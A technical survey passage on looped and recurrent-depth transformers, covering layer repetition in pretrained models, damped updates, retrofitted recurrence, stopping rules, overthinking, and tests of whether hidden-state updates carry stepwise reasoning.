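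Lys, Gripon and colleagues tested this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026), using Gemma2-2B and WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They tried every range of consecutive layers, running each three times. The unmodified model answered 68.75% of the questions correctly. Every looped version did worse, and some fell almost to chance. They attribute the drop to a shift in the states the layers receive, though they measured only accuracy in this experiment.

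Performance also drops in larger models. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B, and its score on the MATH-500 problems fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. The choice of layers matters even with the protective methods described next. Sukthanker and Cameron tested one of these methods with a seven-layer loop at different positions in the same 36-layer model. Loops that started in the first seven layers destroyed the model's performance, those that started at layers 8 to 16 improved it, and later ones were neutral or harmful.

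### Mixing the old state back in

Lys and colleagues limit the shift by averaging. After each repetition, they replace the state with the mean of all the states so far, including the one from the ordinary forward pass:

$$\hat h^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

They chose the layers to repeat by their WinoGrande scores and kept the same layers for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | With averaging | Llama 3 8B | With averaging |
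|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.75 | 69.53 | 76.16 | 76.64 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.30 | 80.01 | 77.69 | 77.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.82 | 53.41 | 59.73 | 59.64 |
| GSM8K | 25.02 | 26.00 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 74.51 | 74.70 | 82.14 | 82.30 |
| MMLU | 53.93 | 54.49 | 34.50 | 33.95 |

Averaging prevents the collapse, but every change in the table is smaller than the score's reported error margin. The paper doesn't report a question-by-question comparison of answers, which could detect smaller effects. The WinoGrande gains also partly reflect the choice of layers. Adding random noise of the same size usually gave slightly lower scores than looping, so the small gains may be real for Gemma, but Llama's results were mixed.

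### Taking smaller steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, derive a similar remedy from differential equations. Such an equation gives the speed and direction in which a state moves at each moment, and Euler's method follows it in a series of straight steps. A block of layers $g$ turns a state $x$ into $x$ plus some correction, which looks like one Euler step of length 1. Running the block $K$ times therefore carries the state to time $K$, while the later layers expect the state at time 1. Chen and colleagues instead take $K$ steps of length $1/K$:

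$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{g(x_k) - x_k}{K}$$

Suppose the state is a single number, 10, and the block multiplies its input by 1.2. An ordinary pass gives 12, and running the block again in full gives 14.4. With $K=2$, the first damped update goes only halfway from 10 to 12:

$$x_1 = 10 + \frac{12 - 10}{2} = 11$$

The second goes halfway from 11 to 13.2, which gives 12.1. The later layers then receive a number close to the 12 they would normally get.

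| Times the block runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps | 12 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 43.0 |
| Damped steps | 12 | 12.1 | 12.16 | 12.18 |

The damped result never exceeds 12.21, the exact solution of the differential equation, however many steps the model takes. The full method stays even closer to ordinary behaviour because it mixes this result with the block's normal output. Because the method barely changes the state, it also can't add much reasoning.

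The differential equation is better at explaining why small steps are safe than why they should help. Training fitted the later layers to the ordinary output, 12, rather than to the exact solution. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, the mean squared error was 0.015 without looping, 0.36 with two damped steps and 2.88 with two full steps. With eight steps, it was 1.04 with damping and 335 without. Damping prevented most of the added error, but the network was still most accurate without looping. On a real model, solvers that follow the equation more accurately also did worse than the simple method.

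### Forty-five combinations of model and benchmark

Chen and colleagues applied their method to seven model families, usually repeating about four middle layers. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 changed by 0.3 points or less, and the other six got worse. The largest gain was Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rise from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The repeated block has to be short. On Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

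These counts probably overstate how reliable the method is. The paper describes a single recipe with no per-benchmark tuning, but its list of settings gives the best configuration found for each combination of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the loop covers layers 15 to 18 on MMLU-Pro and layers 11 to 14 on a medical test. The Qwen3-30B-A3B results are better evidence because the researchers fixed that model's settings before scoring any benchmark. All eight of its accuracy scores rose, by 0.19 to 1.14 points.

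Layers in mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. When a whole block of layers repeats, small changes in the state can make the router pick different experts each time. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat each layer with the same experts before moving on to the next. On one benchmark, repeating the whole block lowered Moonlight's score by 1.45 points, while repeating each layer raised it by 0.51. The layer-by-layer method did worse on another benchmark, where it lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score by 1.40 points and repeating the whole block raised it by 1.00.

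### A module that adjusts the final hidden state

ReLAR, which Hsu and Yao (2026) present in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, learns its updates instead of reusing existing layers. It works on the output of the last layer:

1. The language model reads the question, and a small network compresses its final hidden state $h_0$ into a summary $s_0$ of 256 numbers.
2. A depth controller uses the summary to choose between zero and three updates.
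3. At each update, an action controller chooses a direction $v_t$ of length 1 and a step size $\alpha_t$. The program computes $h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha_t v_t$, adding the same vector at every text position, and revises the summary.
4. A gate mixes the original $h_0$ with a vector computed from the last summary, and the model decodes the normalised result.

The updates don't rerun the transformer's layers, so they can't use attention to look up another fact in the text. This makes them fast, but also more like a learned correction than like the extra layers of a depth loop.

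Hsu and Yao trained the controllers with reinforcement learning and the usual language-model loss. The reward for an update is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a small penalty for computation. They tested several versions on Gemma-2B. PubMedQA contains questions about medical abstracts, GSM-Hard is GSM8K with harder numbers, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents.

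| Version | PubMedQA | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.1 | 48.5 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| One update in a learned direction | 68.9 | 60.2 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Fixed number of updates | 73.0 | 63.8 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| Learned number of updates | 76.7 | 66.7 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Full method | 77.7 | 68.5 | 41.1 | 57.5 |

A single update accounts for 40% to 61% of the full gain, so repetition can't explain all of it. The paper also has no control that adds the same number of weights without repeated updates. The fine-tuned baseline is weak. Gemma-2B scored 73.5% on PubMedQA with five example questions and answers in its prompt, 15 points above that baseline and four below ReLAR. ReLAR is faster, though, taking 0.14 seconds per question against 0.31 with the longer prompt.

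### What target log-likelihood cannot show

Hsu and Yao also measure stable reasoning by the target log-likelihood, which is the log-probability of the correct answer. On average, it rose after each of the three possible updates, but it stayed nearly flat in a model without these updates.

This is weak evidence of stability, because the reward trained the controllers to increase this quantity. Three updates are also too few to tell whether the state settles or drifts steadily in a helpful direction, and the average can rise while some questions get worse. Even a large rise may not change the answer. Raising the correct answer's probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood, but another answer may still be far more likely.

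The measurement also decodes the intermediate state $h_t$ directly, whereas the finished model decodes a mixture of $h_0$ and the summary. Computing the measurement requires the correct answer, so users can't use it to detect that the state is going wrong on a new question.

### Continuing training with a loop

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, convert an ordinary model to Huginn's structure. They use the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as the prelude, the last four as the coda and the eight layers before the coda as the recurrent block. They discard the other six, which keeps 73% of the weights, not counting the embeddings and output head. They also add a new linear layer for the input injection.

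The model then has to learn to work in this form. As with Huginn, training varies the number of updates at random, but here a curriculum gradually raises the mean. In the main experiments, the mean after a fraction $p$ of the curriculum is

$$\left\lceil M\left(1-\sqrt{1-p}\right)\right\rceil$$

where $M$ is the final mean. With $M=32$, the mean is 10 halfway through and 16 after three-quarters, compared with 16 and 24 if it rose in a straight line. Most of the early training is therefore cheap. The choice of optimiser mattered as well. With AdamW, a common choice, the loss spiked and the run failed, while a newer optimiser called Muon trained smoothly.

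McLeish and colleagues converted three models, each with about a billion weights, and trained each on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. They also trained an unlooped counterpart of each model on the same text in the same order. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the versions with a final mean of 32 updates.

| Updates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Unlooped twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
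| TinyLlama | 5.6 | 24.2 | 39.7 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 26.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 44.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 37.1 |

The looped models beat their twins by 12 to 18 points at 32 updates, and most of that gain appears by the eighth update. Comparing against the twins separates the effect of the loop from that of the new training data. The looped Llama scored 44 points above the original's 4.9%, but 32 of those points came from the new data alone.

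Training only on mathematics damaged other abilities. Llama's HellaSwag score fell from 64.2% to 46.2% with the loop, and its twin's fell to 45.8%, so the data was responsible. A better mixture fixed this for TinyLlama. It was first trained on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a step called healing because it repairs the effects of removing layers, and then on 26 billion tokens of mixed text. The looped model matched its twin on HellaSwag (60.4% against 60.3%) and beat it on GSM8K (51.2% against 45.2%). Healing raised the looped model's ARC-Challenge score by five points and the twin's by only 1.3, which suggests more training wasn't the only reason it helped.

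A much smaller retrofit can work on a narrow task. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) adds a loop to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The loop's first pass preserves the original model's behaviour. After training on the intermediate steps, the model computed one step of the task per update, and it kept doing so after later training that graded only final answers. Training 6 million added weights gave 83.8% accuracy, almost the same as training 180 million (84.0%). Accuracy stayed at or above 70% up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth used in training.

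### Two tests for an added loop

Sukthanker and Cameron ask whether an added loop is worth its running cost. If a model has $N$ layers and repeats $m$ of them once, each token costs about

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

times as much. Repeating six of 24 layers gives $c = 30/24 = 1.25$, and the model pays this for every token it ever generates.

They require a looped model to pass two tests. First, it must beat an unlooped model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same batches in the same order. Second, it must beat the best unlooped alternative that uses no more inference compute, such as the unlooped model from the first test with a higher limit on answer length. The first test ignores the compute needed to run the loop, so a loop that fails it isn't worth adding even if compute is unlimited.

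The table gives results for the first test. The first row covers only MATH-500, and each of the others averages its own set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| How the model got its loop | Weights | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, damped steps | 8B | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 0.8B | 44.2 | **48.3** |
| | 4B | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| | 9B | 86.5 | 85.9 |
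| Fine-tuning on at least 400 million tokens | 4B | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| | 9B | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Light fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4B | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| | 9B | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Anchored training before fine-tuning | 4B | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| Anchored training after fine-tuning | 4B | **60.3** | 51.0 |
| Pretraining on 5.2 billion more tokens, then fine-tuning | 0.8B | 31.6 | **37.6** |

Only the differences in bold are statistically significant. Anchored training keeps the model's one-pass output close to the original and rewards extra passes that make the right answer more likely. When anchored training came after fine-tuning, accuracy fell further with every extra pass.

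Only the 0.8B loops also passed the second test. After the short fine-tuning, the looped model scored 48.0%, against 45.1% for the best unlooped alternative. Part of this advantage came from finishing more answers before the token limit. A rule that stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer raised the unlooped twin from 43.9% to 54.2%, above the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8%. The version with extra pretraining also passed, but that pretraining left both the looped and unlooped models worse than fine-tuning the original model did.

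### Why the larger models gained nothing

The benchmarks weren't too easy to show a gain, because the 9B model beat the 4B model by 7.9 points on the five used for the longer fine-tuning. Sukthanker and Cameron use this gap to estimate how many points a loop with $c = 1.29$ should add if its computation were as useful as that of a model with 2.25 times the weights:

$$7.9 \times \frac{\ln 1.29}{\ln 2.25} \approx 2.5$$

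The 95% confidence interval for the 4B loop's effect runs from −1.1 to 1.1 points, which rules out a gain of that size. But earlier comparisons found repeated layers less useful than separate ones. If they are half as useful, the expected gain is about 1.2 points, just outside this interval.

The training-free loop also compared poorly with other uses of the same time. On MATH-500, one version added less than a point to Qwen3-8B's score but took 1.7 times as long. Majority voting over several sampled answers added four to five points, as did switching to the 14B model. When Sukthanker and Cameron trained the 8B model with a previously training-free loop on 33 million tokens, the matching model without the loop improved about as much, and the loop's earlier advantage nearly disappeared.

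These results don't refute McLeish and colleagues, who used about a hundred times more training tokens than the longer fine-tuning and many more updates. Their looped models clearly pass the first test on mathematics, and their tables allow a rough version of the second test. With two updates, the converted TinyLlama runs 4 + 2 × 8 + 4 = 24 layers, close to its twin's 22. At that setting, the version trained with a mean of eight updates scored 34.3% on GSM8K, against the twin's 26.6%. The converted OLMo and Llama run 20 layers with two updates, while their twins run 16. OLMo scored 37.6% against its twin's 35.3%, and Llama scored 36.5% against its twin's 37.1%. So with similar computation, the benefit depends on the model, and the larger gains at eight updates need several times as much computation. McLeish and colleagues didn't test whether sampling several answers would use that computation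 better.

ReLAR hasn't faced either test, since its fine-tuned baseline had fewer weights and a different training objective.

Memory is again the main reason to choose a loop. The looped 0.8B model needs 1.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.1 for the unlooped 4B model. It is only slightly faster, taking 25 milliseconds to generate a token instead of 29. After the same short fine-tuning, it scored 48%, while the larger model scored 83%.

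## Choosing how many updates to run

A model with a loop needs a way to choose how many times to run it on each input. Too few updates leave a long calculation unfinished, while too many can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A stopping rule has to avoid both, usually with no way to check whether the current answer is right.

### Overthinking

The problem predates looped language models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trace it to recurrent networks that were trained on small problems and solved larger ones by running more updates. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that running even more updates could spoil correct answers, which they called overthinking. To fix this, they combined input injection with progressive training, which applies the loss after a random number of updates and stops the backward pass at a random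 earlier update.

A much larger model shows the same effect. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) modifies Gemma 3 27B so that each layer mixes in about 3% of its own output from the previous text position. The model can also pass through all its layers several times before it writes a token. Aviss fine-tuned the modified model and an unmodified baseline copy on school maths problems, then tested both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

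| Model | Passes per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 45.96% |
| SST V2 | 1 | 55.05% |
| | 2 | 46.97% |
| | 3 | 47.47% |
| | 4 | 42.93% |

The 9.09-point gain over the baseline comes from a single pass, with no extra update. One extra pass for every question removes almost all of the gain, and four passes put the model below the baseline. Going from one pass to four turned 36 of 109 right answers wrong and only 12 of 89 wrong answers right. The model was trained for one pass per token, so these extra passes run beyond the trained depth, as Ouro does after its fourth update. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the same single pass scored 51.01% when the questions ran in different batches and tiny rounding differences changed the text the model wrote.

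The paper's headline score, 61.11%, depends on using the answer key to choose the number of passes. Each question gets up to four passes, stopping as soon as the answer is right. Four independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68% of the time, so this procedure raises the score even for random guessing. The score is best read as an upper bound on what a stopping rule could achieve without the answer key.

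### Four stopping rules

Developers have tried several ways to decide when to stop:

- **Fixed number.** Choose $T$ on practice problems, then run $T$ updates on every input.
- **Exit gate (Ouro).** After each update, a small added layer turns the hidden state into a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping now. Stop when the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold $q$.
- **Change in the output (Huginn).** After each update, decode the state into next-token probabilities. Stop when their KL divergence from the previous update's probabilities falls below a threshold.
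- **Change in the update (*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics*).** After each update, record the step $\Delta_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$. Stop when $\|\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1}\|$ is below a threshold twice in a row.

Running a fixed number of updates wastes computation on easy inputs and may stop too early on hard ones, but it is predictable and hard to outperform. The other rules should at least do better than a fixed number that uses the same average computation.

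For Ouro's gate, the total probability of having stopped by update $t$ is

$$1 - (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_t)$$

If the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 after the first three updates, the cumulative probabilities of stopping are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after three updates, and a threshold of 0.4 stops it after two. A user can therefore trade accuracy for speed by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

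Zhu and colleagues first train the gate together with the language model. The training loss rewards spreading the stopping probability over several updates, because otherwise almost all of it ends up on the last one. They then freeze the language model and train the gate to predict whether another update is worthwhile. If the update lowers a token's loss by $I$, counting any increase as zero, the gate's target probability of continuing is

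$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, but no improvement still gives 0.44, so the gate is never trained to stop with confidence. The target also depends only on the next update, so the gate could end a calculation that needs several updates before its result appears.

With this gate, the model scored about 66% on the exam questions in MMLU using an average of 2.5 updates, compared with 67.35% using four. The gate therefore cut the number of updates by more than a third and lowered the score by about 1.4 points. Much of that saving is possible without a gate, since always running three updates scored 66.7%. A fairer comparison at an average of 2.5 updates is to run two updates on half the questions and three on the other half, which would score about 63.6%. Before its special training, the gate scored about 64%, hardly better than this mixture.

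Huginn's stopping rule ignores changes in the hidden state that don't affect the prediction, but it requires computing a score for each word in the vocabulary after every update. According to Aviss, Huginn scored 46% on GSM8K with this rule and 44.8% with a fixed 32 updates, so stopping early didn't reduce accuracy in that test.

A stable output can still be wrong. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin et al., 2026) tested a similar rule on a small arithmetic task that requires carrying digits. Stopping Huginn when its answer stopped changing gave 56% accuracy, while the best fixed number of updates gave 74%. Always running many updates gave 0%. Trying different numbers of updates on 30 labelled examples was enough to find the best one, but that number differed between tasks, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each.

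The rule in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* compares steps by both length and direction. If a state moves in a circle, its steps keep the same length but change direction, so the difference between them stays large and the model continues. The rule's weakness is that it stops the model while the state is still drifting steadily, because the difference between steps of the same length and direction is zero.

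Loosening the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and left perplexity almost unchanged. Stopping on the step's length alone lost quality at the looser thresholds. The advantage over using length alone may come partly from requiring two small values in a row. Late in training, successive steps were 50 to 60 degrees apart. At those angles, two steps of equal length differ by 0.84 to 1 times that length, so the step's length and the difference between successive steps should shrink together. The test used one model about the size of GPT-2.

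The hidden state predicts the benefit of another update better in some models than in others. In Ouro, stopping when the state moved less than a set distance came within one or two points of the trained gate, at an average of two to three updates. In SST V2, the size of a step did not predict whether another pass would help or hurt. Aviss therefore trained a small network to predict, from the hidden state at the first generated token, when another pass would make a right answer wrong. The network raised accuracy to 59.09%, but this was measured on the questions it was trained on. When Aviss left each of the 48 questions that another pass would get wrong out of training in turn, the network identified 29 of them.

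### When further updates cannot change the answer

Under one condition, extra updates are guaranteed to be harmless. Viakhirev and colleagues compare how far the state still has to move with how far it would have to move to change the answer. Let $\delta_t$ be the length of the next step. The total distance still to travel is

$$R_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Let the margin $\mu$ be the distance from the current state to the nearest state that decodes to a different answer. The straight-line distance to any later state $h_s$ can't exceed the length of the path that leads there, so

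$$\|h_s - h_t\| \le \delta_t + \cdots + \delta_{s-1} \le R_t$$

If $R_t < \mu$, every later state is too close to $h_t$ to decode differently, and the answer is final.

With a linear output head, a builder can compute the margin by dividing the leading answer's score advantage over each competing answer by the distance between the two answers' rows in the output matrix. The margin is the smallest result. For example, if the smallest result comes from an advantage of 3 and a distance of 5, the margin is 0.6.

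The remaining distance is harder, because it depends on steps that haven't happened. If each step is $\gamma$ times as long as the last, the sum is

$$R_t = \frac{\delta_t}{1-\gamma}$$

In this table the next step is 0.1 and the margin stays at 0.6:

| Each step shrinks to | Distance still to travel | Updates until the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the last | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
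| 90% | 1 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 280 |

A threshold on step size would not distinguish between the four rows, so a builder also has to estimate how fast the steps shrink and assume that this rate will continue.

If the steps shrink only as $1/t$, as in the earlier example of slow drift, no margin is large enough to guarantee that the answer won't change later. If the boundary is 6 units away in the direction of travel, the answer stays the same for 226 updates and changes at the 227th, when the step is only 0.0044.

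The condition keeps the answer from changing, whether it is right or wrong. A builder can use it to tell when further computation is pointless, but not whether the model has solved the problem.

### Training a model to tolerate extra updates

Viakhirev and colleagues then trained hundreds of small models and measured how each model's updates affected a small disturbance, using the Lyapunov exponent. This is the average logarithm of the factor by which each update multiplies the disturbance. They called a model settling if the exponent was below −0.05, drifting if it was above 0.05, and marginal in between. The labels are based on disturbances rather than the remaining distance, but the two measurements mostly agreed.

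In one group, 164 models had learned their task. The 17 that were settling each lost at most 0.4 percentage points when run for up to 128 updates. Losses exceeded ten points in 30% of the marginal models and 22% of the drifting ones.

Adding a terminal fixed-point objective to the loss could make a drifting model settle. This objective penalises the length of the last training update, $\|h_T - h_{T-1}\|$, to bring the final state close to a fixed point. All the models in the next table used 16 updates during training. The Sudoku and graph models used the researchers' own design, and the addition model was a generic loop. The test problems were harder than any in training but no larger.

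| Task | Penalty | Best accuracy | Largest loss by 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | no | 3% | 4 points |
| | yes | 34% | none |
| Finding reachable nodes in a graph | no | 97% | 37 points |
| | yes | 92% | none |
| Addition with long carries | no | 12% | 91 points |
| | yes | 88% | none |

On Sudoku, the model with the penalty solved 19% of the harder puzzles at its trained depth and 34% with more updates. Most of these puzzles had several solutions, and any valid one counted. The researchers used the test scores to pick the best number of updates for each run, so the reported gain is a little larger than a user would see.

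The penalty had to apply to changes in the hidden state. Penalising changes in the decoded answer instead gave no gain on Sudoku and left the graph model vulnerable to severe overthinking. When the penalty was set to 20 times its usual weight, the Sudoku model solved all its training puzzles but none of the harder ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of the study that proposed STARS, where penalising the size of every step barely helped a small addition model. The difference may arise because penalising only the last step leaves the earlier steps free to do the calculation, but the models and tasks also differed.

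The researchers trained 25 addition models with eight updates and tested them on carries 16 digits long. Only one model got more than half the sums right. Running the models for more updates didn't reduce their accuracy, but it rarely let them solve problems that needed more steps than training had used.

### Whether Huginn settles

By the same measurements, Huginn is one of the models that don't settle. Viakhirev and colleagues followed 2,585 tokens and found none whose steps shrank towards zero. Small disturbances stayed almost exactly the same size, although the researchers acknowledge that normalisation partly forces this.

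Other measurements found that Huginn mostly settles, and different standards explain some of the disagreement. Blayney and colleagues judged settling by the state's direction and allowed some continued movement, so a state that kept circling in a small orbit would count as settled. Viakhirev and colleagues required the movement to die away. But *BeNice!* found that Huginn's relative steps shrank over 32 updates, while Viakhirev and colleagues describe movement at an undiminished rate, and a different threshold can't explain that conflict. Testing the same tokens both ways would help resolve it. The evidence so far supports the claim that the states of most Huginn tokens stay near one direction, but not that they reach a fixed point.

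Huginn's answers can get worse with more updates. On the carrying task, accuracy fell from 69% at eight updates to zero from 32 onwards, where every question got the same wrong answer. Adding the terminal penalty to Huginn didn't help, and using it alone made the model give one constant answer. It worked better to train a small set of added weights to keep the states after 16 to 128 updates close to the original model's state after eight. On a digit-copying task not used to train these weights, accuracy at 128 updates rose from zero to 100% in all ten runs. The repair kept extra updates from harming accuracy, but no repaired model did better than the original did at its best number of updates.

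### A finite window of useful depths

Training can also leave a small bias that does no harm at first and grows with every update. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove this for a simplified model that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. Each update triples the distance over which information has spread. After $t$ updates, the hidden state is

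$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

The matrix $P$ spreads information between neighbouring nodes, and $E$ treats every pair of nodes alike. With $\gamma = 1$, the state would contain only information from the graph. Training leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1 because mixing in a little of $E$ reduces the error from connections that are still incomplete at the trained depth.

The number of useful updates therefore has a lower and an upper limit. If the model runs too few, information hasn't crossed the whole graph and the model misses real connections. It reports connections that don't exist if it runs too many, because the power of $\gamma$ becomes so small that $E$ dominates. The lower limit depends only on the test graph, while the upper limit also depends on training.

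In the paper's example, a model trained with three updates on four-node paths solved 16-node paths with six updates. The formulas give $\gamma \approx 0.999983$ and guarantee correct answers for six to ten updates. False connections appear once the power of $\gamma$ falls below a third, and it is 0.99 after six updates, 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. If training had used only two updates, the upper limit would be below the lower one, so no number of updates would be guaranteed to give correct answers.

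Training with more updates widens the window but can be harder. In one test with equal compute, models trained with up to four updates learned the task, but those trained with six or eight barely improved unless $\gamma$ started closer to 1. The proof assumes attention without a softmax, no feedforward layers, unlimited training data and symmetric starting weights. It shows how a window can arise, but its formulas don't give the limits for a language model.

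### Reaching an answer and keeping it

If an answer appears at one update and disappears later, training may never have required the model to keep it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with simple machines with four to eight states. Each input symbol moves the machine to a new state and produces an output. The model reads the machine's rules and 32 symbols, and must give the state and output after the last one. It learned to process one symbol per update, so the answer for position 10 appeared at update 10.

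When training checked only the last position, accuracy was 100% after 32 updates, 61% after 33 and 22.3% after 64. Checking one randomly chosen position per example instead kept accuracy at 99.8% after 64 updates. The answer at position 10 appears after update 10, so if training checks it after update 32, the model has to preserve it for 22 updates. Checking only the last position never requires this, because that answer is checked as soon as it appears.

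Varying the number of updates during training also helped. Models that always trained with four more updates than symbols were 30.0% accurate at update 64, while models that trained with zero to eight more were 85.6% accurate. Both groups averaged the same number of training updates.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Bansal's progressive training in this setting. Only one of three models learned the task with the shortened backward pass. All three learned it with a full backward pass and the same random stopping points, and accuracy was still 97.9% at update 64. In this small test, the random stopping points therefore seem to matter more than the shortened backward pass.

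Stopping each token separately may reduce accuracy, even in a model that keeps its answers. In Universal Transformers, a position that halts keeps its state unchanged while the others continue. Zhou and colleagues froze positions in the same way, each as soon as its answer appeared. In the models that had kept 99.8% of their answers, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to 4.1%. The frozen positions could still produce their own answers, but later positions could no longer use their states as input. Waiting two more updates before freezing restored accuracy to 99.8%, while models trained with random stopping points needed four more updates.

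A maze solver that Bansal and colleagues trained to avoid overthinking behaved similarly. With no pixels frozen, it solved all 32 test mazes at every update from 25 to 120. When each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer stopped changing, it solved none. It solved 28 when each pixel was frozen two updates later, and all 32 when the delay was four updates. A program that halts tokens separately should therefore either wait a few updates after the answer appears, or save the answer and let the hidden state keep changing.

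## Checking that the updates carry the reasoning

A model may answer better with more updates without working through the problem in steps. At least three other things could raise its score. Extra passes add computation even if the intermediate states hold nothing specific to the question, so researchers compare latent tokens with blank ones. The data may contain a shortcut, as it did when Kohli and colleagues' models seemed to follow chains of 80 facts. Training may also have improved the weights themselves, as Coconut's training stages seem to have done on ProsQA.

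### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a model answers (2 × 3) + 1 without writing anything down. If it works in steps, some hidden state should hold the intermediate result, 6. A second question, (2 × 4) − 3, has the intermediate result 8 and the answer 5. Copying a hidden state from the second run into the first has three informative outcomes:

| Answer to the first question after the swap | Likely explanation |
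|---|---|
| 9 | The state held the 8, and the model added its own 1 |
| 5 | The state held the second question's answer, or the whole second question |
| 7 | The model ignored the state, or recomputed what the swap had removed |

Only the first outcome is good evidence of a reasoning step. A full check would go as follows:

1. Choose problems that the model solves and that have known intermediate results. Decode the state after every update and see whether those results appear in the right order.
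2. Replace the states with random vectors of the same length, then with an average state from other problems, and then remove them. Measure accuracy each time.
3. Swap states between pairs of problems and count how often the answer changes to the predicted one. In a loop, maintain the change through all the remaining updates.
4. Test on problems where an easy cue points to the wrong answer, and compare the model with one that had the same training but no latent steps.

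The fourth test comes last because a model can store a shortcut in its hidden states, and the first three tests could then succeed. A null result has several possible meanings at each stage:

| Test | Null result | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | No intermediate results appear | There are none, the decoder can't read them, or several steps happen within one update |
| Replace | Accuracy stays the same | The model doesn't use the content, later updates rebuild it, or the change was too narrow |
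| Swap | The answer stays the same | As for replacement, or the model is too weak at the task for a swap to work |
| Remove the shortcut | Accuracy stays the same | The model doesn't rely on that shortcut, though it may rely on another |

### Decoding the states

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They told the model to give only the final answer and ran 16 updates on questions such as (9 + 8) × 2. Huginn answered 19% of 2,000 questions correctly. The main test used 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

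The intermediate digit and the answer both rose quickly towards the top of the decoded list, with the answer ahead. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate digit should have risen first. Around the sixth update, the intermediate digit moved ahead of the answer in most examples. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the researchers didn't test this.

The choice of decoder strongly affected what they could read. When they applied the output head directly to the state after the fourth recurrent layer, they got words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When they passed the same state through the coda first, they got digits. The pattern reversed after the first recurrent layer, so with only one decoder they would have missed the digits at one of the two layers.

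The questions were also very short. Each update runs four layers, which might be enough to do both operations, in which case the two results would appear together. Lu and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out latent steps. Still, extra updates helped Huginn little when it didn't write out its reasoning. Its GSM8K score was 3.1% with four updates, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256, compared with 24.9% when it wrote out its steps.

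Ouro shows clearer signs of intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) decodes the states of its 2.6-billion-weight version, using an estimate from 1,000 texts of how a state affects a later one. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the states decoded to words such as "footwear" during the first update and to "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, during the second. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower's country, they decoded to "Paris" after a single update. The prompts were hand-picked, but the order of the decoded words is what stepwise reasoning would produce.

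Most words in a longer answer don't need such a sequence. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded when the most likely next token stopped changing. In Ouro, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo 2, this happened at the first update for 76% to 89% of answer tokens. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens settled at the first update, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 updates. Harder maths problems made almost no difference to when tokens settled.

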